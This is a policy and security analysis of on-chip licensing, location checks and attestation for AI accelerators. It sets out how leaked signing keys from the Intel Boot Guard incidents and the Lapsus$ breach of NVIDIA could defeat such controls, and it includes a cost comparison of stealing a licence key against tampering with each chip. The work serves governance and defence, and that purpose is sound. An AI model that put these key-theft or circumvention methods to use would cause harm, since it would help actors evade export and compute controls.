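Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the silicon of each accelerator. Each circuit controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing data, and keeps its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The circuit generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence for that number. The circuit verifies the signature and adds to the allowance. Every operation then uses up some of the allowance, and when it runs out, the operation stops. Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

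The regulator signs licences with a private key, called the licence key. The matching public key is built into the chip's circuit, so the chip contains no secret for its owner to extract. But anyone who stole the licence key could issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts its signatures.

If firmware enforces the licence, the chipmaker's firmware-signing key is just as useful to a thief, who could sign firmware that omits the licence check. Petrie's circuits would resist this attack because they treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the processor that delivers the licences. Malicious firmware could therefore withhold a licence but not forge one.

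Petrie also suggests mixing in circuits of other designs, in case someone breaks the cryptography. One of these designs uses no cryptography. Each circuit holds 10,000 secret bits, the regulator has a copy of them, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of the bits, which the circuit chooses at random. After 100 licences, an owner who had recorded them all would know at most half the bits. To forge the next licence, the owner would have to guess the other 25 or so, which takes about 34 million attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second.

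A thief with the regulator's copy of the secrets would not have to guess them. Somebody must also write the secrets into the circuits during manufacture, so the chipmaker or its factory would probably handle them too. In a mixed design, a thief with only the licence key still could not satisfy the other circuits, but the regulator and the factory would have to protect a large database of secrets, which the public-key design avoids.

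### Signed reports of use

A chip could also count its own operations and sign the total. According to the RAND paper, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic over its NVLink and PCIe connections. A regulator could compare the totals with what the owner declared. Ansari also describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Firmware would regularly save a hash of the model's weights during training, and inspectors would later compare a sample of these hashes with the developer's records.

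A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip, and produces verifiable records of what the chip has done.

These reports are only as reliable as the key that signs them. An owner with a copy of a chip's attestation key could run a huge training job and sign a report that the chip had been idle. An owner with the firmware-signing key could do something similar on current GPUs because, as Ansari notes, firmware can access the counters. The regulator might notice the altered firmware from its measurements, though this is uncertain for the FSP and SEC2, as in the hospital's case. An owner could also send no report, and the regulator would be suspicious only if it knew the chip existed.

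Recovery from a theft depends on where the check happens. The regulator runs the verifier for location checks and usage reports, so it can reject a stolen key as soon as it learns of the theft. But the chip itself checks licences, often offline and in the hands of someone who benefits from the theft. That owner has no reason to install an update that rejects licences signed with the stolen key, and in Petrie's design no update could change the public key. A stolen licence key would therefore remain useful for as long as the chips were in use.

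### How the threat analyses treat key theft

Petrie concludes that the theft of licence keys would completely bypass the off-switch. He recommends storing the keys in HSMs behind strong physical access controls, requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

He mainly considers an adversary that is a secret non-state project with a $1 billion budget, seeking to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He also considers a state that may take part in chip design and manufacture. To detect hidden changes to the circuit, he proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to photograph their wiring. This could find an added backdoor, but it would not reveal a stolen key, because the chips would still match the design.

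Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to recover secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. States can reverse-engineer chips and edit their circuits with ion beams. Ansari argues that even states could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The more serious threat from states, in Ansari's view, is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, because it would affect a whole production run.

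Ansari concludes from this that governance hardware doesn't need perfect protection. Tampering should cost the first two kinds of attacker more than compliance, and should leave evidence when a state does it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. The analysis does not assign key theft to any tier, and including it weakens the conclusion. One theft can affect as many chips as a backdoor can, and an inspector who cuts open a chip running on forged licences will find nothing wrong with it. A chip registry might still show that the regulator never issued those licences, but only if inspectors could find the chip and read its licence history.

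The FlexHEG proposal focuses on protecting the secrets stored in the chip. Its enclosure erases them when it detects an intrusion and can blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. The proposal acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. Even a perfect enclosure protects only the copy of a key inside it, so it would not help if someone stole another copy from the maker or regulator. For licences, the proposal suggests requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments, which would make a key stolen from any one of them less useful.

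According to Ansari's summary, the RAND paper calls for more research into whether these mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's possession. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Petrie's calculations assume that each chip is used for five years. If one licence key covered every chip sold during deployment, the regulator would have to keep it secret for about nine years. Using a separate key for each batch would shorten that period.

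### When theft is cheaper than tampering

An owner who wants to escape a licence requirement can tamper with each chip or obtain the licence key. Tampering costs money for every chip, while the key has to be stolen only once. If tampering costs *c* per chip and the theft costs *K*, theft is cheaper for any fleet larger than

N = K / c

Suppose, for illustration, that tampering costs $5,000 per chip, including equipment, labour and broken chips, and that stealing the key costs $50 million. The two would then cost the same for a fleet of 10,000 chips.

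| Chips to unlock | Cost of tampering | Cost of stealing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 100,000 | $500 million | $50 million |

Better physical protection of chips makes the key a more attractive target. If Petrie's thousands of circuits raised the cost of tampering to $50,000 per chip, stealing the key would be cheaper for any fleet above 1,000 chips. The defence would still be worthwhile because it would stop owners who could not steal the key. But the regulator would have to protect the key better.

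The simple formula leaves out several costs. Tampering may require research before it unlocks the first chip. If that research cost $20 million, the two methods would cost the same at 6,000 chips instead of 10,000. Theft may also fail. If each attempt cost $50 million and had a one-in-four chance of success, obtaining the key would cost $200 million on average, and the threshold would rise from 10,000 chips to 40,000.

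Batch keys could remove theft's cost advantage over tampering. If each key covered 2,000 chips and each theft cost another $50 million, a thief would pay $25,000 per chip, five times the assumed cost of tampering. This works only if each key has to be stolen separately. A regulator that kept all its batch keys in one place could lose them all in one break-in.

Petrie's hypothetical project has up to $100,000 to spend on each of 10,000 chips, so on these numbers it could afford either method. A state might also use one stolen key on many companies' chips, or on chips it had not yet bought. Theft is then easier to justify, because the state can spread the cost over every chip the key could unlock for it and its allies.

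An attacker extracting identity keys from chips would pay for each extraction, but one who stole a factory's database of keys, if it had one, would pay only once.

### Disabling other people's chips

A thief might want to stop a rival's chips rather than unlock its own. In Petrie's design, a stolen licence key would not let it do this, because the key can't withdraw permission to run once granted, and a chip stops only when its allowance runs out. The thief would instead have to destroy the regulator's keys, take over its licensing service or cut the connection to it.

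Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations. Backups make losing the keys less likely but give thieves more places to steal them from. He also proposes licences that last for days, so that the regulator has time to deliver new ones another way if the network fails. But because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it powers on, a power cut during a network failure would leave the chips unusable until new licences arrived, even if they had just been licensed.

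A chip that obeyed a signed command to switch off would be much more dangerous if the command key were stolen, because the thief could send the command to every chip within reach. Petrie's reason for rejecting this approach is instead that the owner of a smuggled chip can disconnect or shield it so that the command never arrives.

The firmware-signing key already gives a thief some power to sabotage existing GPUs by signing firmware that stops them from working. The thief would still need access to each owner's machines to install it.

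The argument over kill switches became public in the summer of 2025. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had summoned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with its chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the chips had location tracking and remote shutdown functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips have such functions.

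NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, also argues that governments should not require such functions. It says a permanent control beyond the owner's reach would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA adds that its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a shutdown could be dangerous. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could use stored copies of the keys to read users' messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in the system. NVIDIA prefers optional software that customers control.

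NVIDIA is right that a kill switch would create a single point of failure, and the danger is greatest with a universal command to switch off. The comparison with Clipper fits less well, because a thief with Clipper's stored keys could have read private messages, while a stolen licence key decrypts nothing. NVIDIA's customers already depend on its signing and certificate keys, which are also central points of failure. A licensing system would add another, but its failure, unlike theirs, could stop working machines.

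Supporters of location checks answer that a mechanism can report a chip's location without being able to disable the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, NVIDIA could not use its own monitoring software to switch off smuggled GPUs it discovered in China. A thief who took over that system could not do so either. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that prototypes already run on H100s and that NVIDIA has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop".

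These replies defend reporting but largely don't answer NVIDIA's objection to kill switches. Reporting has risks too, since a thief with a company's identity keys could answer location checks from a forbidden country and make the company look like a smuggler. But officials would have to decide what to do about the false reports, and the company could invite them to inspect the chips, whereas a false shutdown command would leave no time for either.

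### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own tracking

No US law required location checks on exported AI chips as of early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing one. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and a committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported. Congress had not yet released or passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

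Eastland's sources said the measure had changed little in the final negotiations. The most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The department could choose on-site audits, formal statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, or location checks by timed signals, which are the only option that depends on keys in the chip.

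The June text does not direct the department to require a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area, a kill switch, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. A stolen key would allow false reports under the Act, but the Act would not give the thief a way to stop anyone's chips.

The text also covers tampering, but less strictly than before. The committee's March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks and signs of tampering. In Huizenga's version, the rule "may include" one. Rehman also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms had grown from 180 days in the original bill to a year.

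Within two years, the department would have to assess stronger mechanisms and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. The estimate has to cover tampering and any other method of circumvention, so it could include key theft. An estimate that covered only physical attacks on individual chips would be too high for any fleet large enough that stealing a key would be cheaper.

NVIDIA has meanwhile introduced tracking of its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software, which NVIDIA had preferred to hardware controls, had been optional for these companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers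 more than 100,000 GPUs and uses communication delays, among other data, to judge whether they are where they should be. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who do not comply.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software runs on the owner's computer, where it reads data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA. It cannot change the computer's settings. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, it also has the GPUs attested daily or on request, and an owner would need a stolen key or a flaw in the GPU to deceive that check. It does not offer attestation on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, so a dishonest owner could probably falsify their data without a stolen key. NVIDIA's description does not mention a signed reply to a timing test, even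 for the newer GPUs. If the GPU signs only its firmware measurements, a valid signature shows that the GPU is genuine but not where it is.

Chip licensing may come before Congress again in 2027. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, originally wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that he now plans a separate proposal requiring every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. Foster also said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply with the Act's location requirements, but had put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called those requirements untested and potentially unfeasible.

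Foster has not published the new proposal, so it is unclear who would sign the licences or whether a chip could replace a compromised key. Those choices would determine how much a thief could gain from the licence key and how long the damage would last.

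## The MSI leak and other leaks of Intel Boot Guard keys

Intel Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware before the PC runs it. Private keys for Boot Guard leaked in three incidents between 2022 and 2025, and some PCs already in use will trust a leaked key for as long as the PCs work. These keys do much the same job as an accelerator maker's firmware-signing key, so the incidents show some of the ways such a key can leak.

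### How Boot Guard checks firmware

A PC keeps its firmware, the software that starts the machine and loads the operating system, in a flash chip on the motherboard. An intruder who can write to that chip can replace the firmware, and the replacement stays in place even if the owner reinstalls the operating system or changes the hard drive. Intel designed Boot Guard to stop the PC from running such replacement firmware.

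Intel makes the processor and the chipset (the chip that connects the processor to the rest of the board) and writes the program that checks the firmware. The board maker, such as MSI or Lenovo, supplies the firmware and signs it with its own keys. Before selling a machine, the board maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset.

*Intel® Boot Guard*, part of a guide for firmware developers, describes the order of the checks. When the PC powers on, code inside the processor verifies Intel's signature on the checking program and runs it. The program then looks for the key manifest, a short file signed by the board maker. The program compares the hash of the signing key with the hash in the fuses and, if they match, checks the signature.

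The key manifest contains the hash of a second public key, which also belongs to the board maker. The program uses that key to verify another file, the boot policy manifest. That file contains the hash of the first boot block, the earliest part of the board maker's firmware. If the first boot block has the right hash, it starts and then checks the rest of the firmware.

Binarly, a firmware-security company that has analysed all three leaks, says in *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) that Intel put the key manifest in the middle to give manufacturers some flexibility. A board maker can use one key for a whole series of products and a different boot policy key for each model.

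Having two keys also helps with some leaks. If only the boot policy key leaks, the board maker can generate a new one, put its hash in a new key manifest and distribute both as a firmware update. The old key manifest still has a valid signature, though, so the update helps only if the machine blocks a rollback to that manifest.

A leak of the key that signs the key manifest has no such remedy. The manufacturer cannot rewrite the hash in the chipset's fuses, so the machine would reject any key manifest signed with a new key. The manufacturer can fuse a new hash into machines it has not yet built, but those it has already sold will still accept the leaked key. Binarly advises treating Boot Guard on such machines as disabled.

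Some manufacturers have given up the advantage of having two keys by using the same key for both manifests. Lenovo did this on some ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre devices, so one leak would compromise the whole chain on those devices. Across Lenovo's public firmware, however, Binarly found 72 different keys for key manifests and 74 for boot policy manifests since 2015, which limits how many machines any one leak can affect.

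### The break-in at MSI

In early April 2023 MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops, motherboards and graphics cards, confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems. A ransomware group called Money Message claimed responsibility. The group demanded $4 million to return or delete the data it had taken, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023). It claimed to have 1.5 terabytes, and *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives the same size for the archive the group later released.

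The ransomware group knew that it had keys. ThreatDown's *Ransomware attack on MSI led to compromised Intel Boot Guard private keys*, citing BleepingComputer, quotes a chat in which a member told MSI that the group could sign custom firmware modules.

MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its own website. It refused to pay and, according to TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*, said the theft posed no real threat to its business. Money Message then began publishing the files. iTnews' *MSI Boot Guard keys leaked* reported that Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, announced on 4 May that his company had found "a vast number of private keys" in the files.

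Matrosov and Pagani counted 27 keys for signing firmware updates in the files, along with four Boot Guard keys and one key that computer makers use for debugging (Intel calls it an OEM key).

The update keys and Boot Guard keys are more dangerous together. An attacker with only the Boot Guard keys can sign malicious firmware that the PC will run, but still has to write it to the flash chip, perhaps by opening the case. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) describes how an attacker with the matching update key could instead disguise the firmware as a normal update. The attacker would need administrator rights on the PC but would not need to exploit a further flaw in its firmware. Binarly cites researchers who signed modified firmware with the leaked Boot Guard keys and installed it on an MSI device.

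Intel's chips have a locked state for normal use and two main unlocked states. In the "orange" state, a computer maker can debug the parts it is responsible for, and in the "red" state, Intel can debug everything. The leaked OEM key unlocks the orange state and can also approve some firmware, so Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) rates it as more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. The same key had also leaked in source code from ASUS, and Binarly found it on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs, so it worked on several other companies' products.

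Binarly also searched the firmware on MSI's website for malicious changes and concluded that the intruders had not made any. They appear to have copied MSI's keys without tampering with its products.

### How many products the MSI leak affected

Most reports put the number of MSI products whose firmware-update keys were leaked at 57, but they give either 116 or 166 for those with exposed Boot Guard keys. Both figures come from Binarly. In May 2023 Duo and Help Net Security reported 116, while iTnews reported 166 and mentioned Binarly's GitHub list of affected products. Binarly's post that July also gave 166. Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani again gave 116, specifying that these were MSI devices affected by four keys.

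Both numbers were in circulation within days of the leak, so the difference is not just a result of Binarly finding more products over time. One may be a typing error, or the longer list may have counted something else. Binarly does not explain the difference in its later posts. The lower figure is better to use because it is more recent and its scope is exactly defined.

Adding 57 to 116 would count some products twice. Binarly found 57 products affected by both the Boot Guard keys and the update keys, so the smaller group probably lies entirely within the larger one. These figures count product models, and Binarly has not estimated how many individual machines they represent.

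### The Alder Lake leak and a misplaced reassurance

The first of the three leaks came in autumn 2022, when about 6 gigabytes of firmware files for Alder Lake, then a new generation of Intel processors, appeared on GitHub and the forum 4chan. The files included Intel's reference code, which computer makers adapt for their own products, and versions of it by the firmware supplier Insyde and by Lenovo. Matrosov and Pagani associate the leak with LCFC, a manufacturer of Lenovo computers. Duo attributes it to a break-in at a computer maker, but Matrosov and Pagani write that nobody knows whether the person who created the GitHub repository was an attacker or had made an honest mistake.

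Intel said a third party appeared to have leaked its code. In a statement quoted in CNCF TAG Security's *Intel's Alder Lake BIOS leaked*, Intel added that it did not expect new vulnerabilities because it did not rely on keeping code secret. That answer is reasonable for source code, but the files also contained private keys, which are useful only while secret.

Binarly examined the keys in November 2022. It found Boot Guard keys for four product lines, but no public Lenovo firmware that used them. Intel's checking program in the leaked files was also flagged as a debug version. Binarly concluded that the keys were meant for debug builds and wrote that "most likely we will never see such devices in the wild".

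This turned out to be wrong. By July 2023 Binarly had found Intel and Supermicro devices that used one of the leaked keys, and in 2025 Matrosov and Pagani listed 47 affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. They counted five Boot Guard keys in the leak, whereas Binarly had originally counted eight. Some of the eight may have been duplicates, since Lenovo tends to use one key for both manifests.

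ThreatDown nevertheless quoted the remark about debug builds as Binarly's assessment of the MSI leak. Binarly wrote that remark five months before the break-in at MSI, so it gives no reassurance about MSI's keys. In its July 2023 post on MSI, Binarly did say that the Intel OEM key might be left over from pre-production work, but it said this only about that key, which it had already found on products from five companies.

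The first warnings about the MSI leak overstated its reach. On 5 May 2023 Matrosov wrote on Twitter that the leak of the OEM key was "causing an impact on the entire ecosystem". He also told BleepingComputer that the leaked Boot Guard keys made the feature useless, and not only for MSI's customers. Later counts showed that the four Boot Guard keys affected MSI devices, while the OEM key affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

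Part of the confusion comes from treating two leaks as one. In July 2023 Binarly wrote that the MSI leak affected Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, but those are the three companies it counted as affected by the Alder Lake leak. This may also explain why Binarly and Supermicro appear to contradict each other. Supermicro told ServeTheHome in May that its products were not affected (*Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023), but it was answering a question about the MSI leak. The key that Binarly later found on Supermicro devices came from the Alder Lake files.

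Three companies used the same private key, which is still odd. Binarly first suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. Intel later explained that some manufacturers had shipped products with the example keys from its reference code instead of making their own. Binarly accepted that this could happen but asked why Intel's own servers had the same fault. It argued that good documentation was not enough and that someone had to check the finished products. A test key from another firmware supplier, AMI, spread among PC makers in a similar way.

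### Clevo's update package

Clevo builds laptops that other companies sell under their own names. In March 2025 Thierry Laurion told Binarly about a forum post claiming that one of Clevo's firmware updates contained Boot Guard keys. Clevo had published the update package itself, so anyone could download it without breaking in. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the package also included user manuals and internal tools. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) confirms that a program in the package contained the private keys for both manifests.

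Binarly searched its collection of firmware for the matching public keys and found them in 15 firmware images. Twelve were for Gigabyte laptops, one was for an XPG laptop and two had only the generic name "NoteBook". The newest dated from February 2025, a month before the report.

The response was slow. When the CERT Coordination Center published *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* in October 2025, Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but had not announced a remedy. The center had contacted 25 companies and organisations. It listed seven as unaffected and the status of the other 18, including Clevo and Gigabyte, as unknown.

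### Whether anyone has used the keys

No one has publicly reported an attack that used any of these keys. ThreatDown knew of none in 2023, and Matrosov and Pagani's review of the leaks two years later mentions none. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025), last updated in April 2026, gives the Clevo leak a score of 0.00017, or about one in 6,000, on a widely used scale that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days.

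This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Binarly warns that most security software would not notice malicious firmware signed with the MSI keys, and the model behind Tenable's score is trained on attacks that someone has detected. Still, criminals who can get administrator rights on a PC usually have easier ways to make money, so it would not be surprising if few had bothered with firmware.

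### How far the comparison with accelerators goes

Fused hashes could cause the same problem in accelerators. Designers can prepare by, for instance, fusing in the hashes of several keys and providing a way to cancel one. The Open Compute Project's *Secure Boot*, a specification for data-centre equipment, requires a way to revoke or replace the key that verifies firmware. NVIDIA's ability to revoke old firmware would not be enough by itself, because a thief with the signing key could give malicious firmware a newer version number.

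Sharing keys also spreads the damage from a leak. MSI's four Boot Guard keys covered an average of 29 products each, and the example key in Intel's reference code reached companies that had no dealings with the source of the leak. An accelerator company that bought its security block design from a supplier could likewise ship products with an example key. This seems less likely at NVIDIA, which designs much more of its own hardware and firmware.

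How MSI stored its keys may matter most for judging the risk of theft. Binarly concluded that MSI had kept them in the same folders as its source code. A thief who copied the source code therefore got the keys without having to look for them. Binarly also said that most tools for creating Boot Guard keys expect to read the private key from an ordinary file. Hackers stole internal files from NVIDIA in 2022 too, but whether a similar theft would yield its firmware-signing key depends on where NVIDIA keeps it.

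The comparison is weakest for the secrets that support attestation, because MSI makes boards, not processors. *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty, 2019) distinguishes two sets of fuses in Intel's chipsets. Intel writes one set, which includes secret keys unique to each chip, before it ships the chip. The board maker writes the other set, which includes the hash of its public key. All the leaked Boot Guard keys correspond to the board maker's fuses.

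| Accelerator maker's secret | Nearest equivalent in an Intel PC | Found in these leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Board maker's Boot Guard and update keys | Yes |
| | Intel's production keys for its own code | No, according to Intel |
| Debug-unlock credential | OEM key for the computer maker's parts | Yes |
| | Intel's credential for the whole chip | No |
| Device identity keys | Secrets that Intel fuses into each chip | No |
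| Provisioning authority's key | Intel's keys for certifying its processors | No |

Intel's own record is therefore the better comparison for NVIDIA. In *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, Intel says that, to its knowledge, none of its production signing keys has leaked, and that it protects them with HSMs. It says the leaked keys were test keys it had given to computer makers, and that some of these keys had ended up in finished products. Binarly pointed to one possible exception, a private key in the Alder Lake files that it thought Intel used to sign its own firmware for the sensor hub, a small processor that handles a PC's sensors. Intel's statement implies that this was a test key as well. Intel has an obvious interest in saying so, but none of Binarly's findings contradict it.

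A forged signature would also be less useful against a customer who attests a GPU. Most PC owners never request an independent report of what their machine loaded, so they rely on Boot Guard alone to catch malicious firmware. Attestation would give the hospital in the earlier example a second check, which would probably expose a malicious GSP program but might not expose malicious firmware in the FSP or SEC2.

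In other ways an accelerator maker's key would be more useful to an attacker. An attacker with MSI's keys still needs to get into someone else's PC, but a dishonest cloud operator or the owner of a smuggled GPU already controls the machine. Boot Guard also divides its keys among many board makers, so the MSI leak did not affect most Intel PCs. NVIDIA signs the firmware for all its GPUs, and a single key could cover an entire generation.

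These incidents became public because Money Message published MSI's keys to punish the company for not paying, and Clevo published keys by accident. A government that stole an accelerator maker's key would want to keep the theft secret so that it could keep using the key.

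## Break-ins at chipmakers and what stolen designs are worth

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and stole internal files. The files it published included source code for GPU drivers and two old certificates for signing drivers. No one has publicly reported the leak of an NVIDIA GPU firmware-signing key or attestation key. Two more groups claimed in November and December 2026 to have confidential NVIDIA files, but NVIDIA had confirmed neither claim by 4 December.

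A thief who has a chip's design but none of its keys cannot sign firmware or forge a certificate. The design may still help the thief find a flaw that makes the keys unnecessary.

### The Lapsus$ break-in at NVIDIA

NVIDIA discovered the intrusion on 23 February. According to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022), the intruders took employee passwords and "some NVIDIA proprietary information", and all employees had to change their passwords. The company found no sign of ransomware. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* (2022), an entry in a public database of leaked accounts, lists 71,300 affected accounts. Ionut Arghire of SecurityWeek reported that the hackers had stolen email addresses and password hashes and cracked many of the passwords.

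On 24 February, Lapsus$ claimed that it had held administrator access to several NVIDIA systems for about a week and had copied 1 terabyte of data. NVIDIA never confirmed that amount. The group said it had hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, documentation, private software tools and "everything about Falcon", the security processor in NVIDIA's GPUs (Constantin, 2022, *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*).

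Lapsus$ was not especially sophisticated. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government study, describes it as a loosely organised group with some teenage members and says it used no previously unknown software flaws. Lapsus$ and similar groups bought stolen logins, tricked employees and searched for badly stored passwords, finding some in a spreadsheet and a script. The review does not explain how Lapsus$ entered NVIDIA's network.

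It is also unclear how much NVIDIA data the group published. Constantin and other journalists reported 20 gigabytes in early March 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which does not name NVIDIA but cites articles about it, gives about 150 gigabytes. Its figure may include later releases or count the files after decompression. Even 150 gigabytes would be only 15 per cent of the terabyte Lapsus$ claimed, so the rest either stayed private or never existed.

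*Nvidia Hacked*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest description of the published files. They included source code for NVIDIA's drivers, including those for data-centre and AI GPUs, and for DLSS, its software for sharpening game images. They also included architecture configuration files for two GPU generations that NVIDIA had not yet released, one of them Hopper, the generation of the H100. A rival could learn from these configuration files how NVIDIA had arranged the new chips. But they are not the circuit design of the security block, and SemiAnalysis does not mention boot ROM code.

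The Falcon documents would matter more to an attacker. Falcon is a small processor design that NVIDIA has used for many jobs inside its chips. TechPowerUp (2023) reports that with the Maxwell generation, NVIDIA added a Falcon security processor that stops a GPU from starting with unauthorised firmware. SEC2, one of the processors in the H100's security block, belongs to the same family. Complete documentation could therefore have helped someone attack the H100, although NVIDIA had added new protections by then. It is unclear whether Lapsus$ ever published the Falcon documents.

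### The demand to remove the mining limiter

Lapsus$ at first wanted NVIDIA to remove Lite Hash Rate rather than pay money. This feature halved the speed at which some graphics cards mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to Naked Security's *Ransomware with a difference* (2022). Miners had been buying so many cards that gamers could not find any, and NVIDIA hoped the feature would make the cards less attractive to miners.

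The group threatened to publish what it called the "hw folder", apparently the hardware files, unless NVIDIA issued a firmware update that removed the limiter from its RTX 30 series cards. Naked Security pointed out that the hackers were also selling their own tool to unlock the cards, which nobody would need if NVIDIA gave in.

According to SemiAnalysis, Lapsus$ used the stolen source code to rebuild the driver without the limiter, then offered it for $10 and later for $1 million. The Cyber Safety Review Board also reports the $1 million price, plus a share of the buyer's proceeds, and says nobody knows whether the group made any money from it. Constantin reports that Lapsus$ also released a tool that it claimed could bypass the limiter without changing the card's firmware.

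Lapsus$ later demanded that NVIDIA make its drivers open source and set a Friday deadline. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*, the group released no more NVIDIA files that day. It published files from Samsung instead and told its followers to be patient. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts told the Board that some victims had paid.

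The mining limiter was a commercial restriction rather than a security feature, but like the governance mechanisms discussed earlier, it let the maker restrict what owners could do with their chips. Within about a year of its introduction, thieves had a reason to attack the maker to get rid of it. An export licence enforced by the chip would give owners of smuggled accelerators a similar reason, and some of them would have far more money than Lapsus$.

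### Old certificates that Windows still accepted

The most direct harm came from two certificates that NVIDIA had once used to sign its Windows drivers. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. A certificate is public, so the thieves must also have had the matching private keys, which let them make any program look like NVIDIA's.

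Windows normally rejects programs and drivers signed with an expired certificate, but it made an exception for old certificates, presumably so that old drivers would keep working. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that a certificate issued after 29 July 2015 needs a timestamp to be trusted after it expires, as evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. Older certificates did not need one, so Windows still accepted drivers signed with either of the stolen certificates, as the researcher Bill Demirkapi pointed out.

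NVIDIA's advice not to trust any certificate after its expiry date was sound, but ordinary users could not easily follow it when their operating system had a different rule. Constantin adds that Windows 10 had required a stricter type of certificate since version 1607 if Secure Boot was on, so the danger was greatest on older systems.

Criminals began using the certificates within days. By 4 March researchers had found them on copies of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords, and on a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) warned that users might mistake the signed files for genuine NVIDIA updates.

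More capable attackers used the certificates later. A driver can reach the most privileged parts of Windows, so a malicious one can disable the security software that would detect an intrusion. *Scattered Spider attempts to avoid detection*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a criminal group that tried this with several versions of a malicious driver, some signed with a stolen NVIDIA certificate. CrowdStrike says its product blocked the attempt. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a similar driver from another attack and traces its certificate to the Lapsus$ leak.

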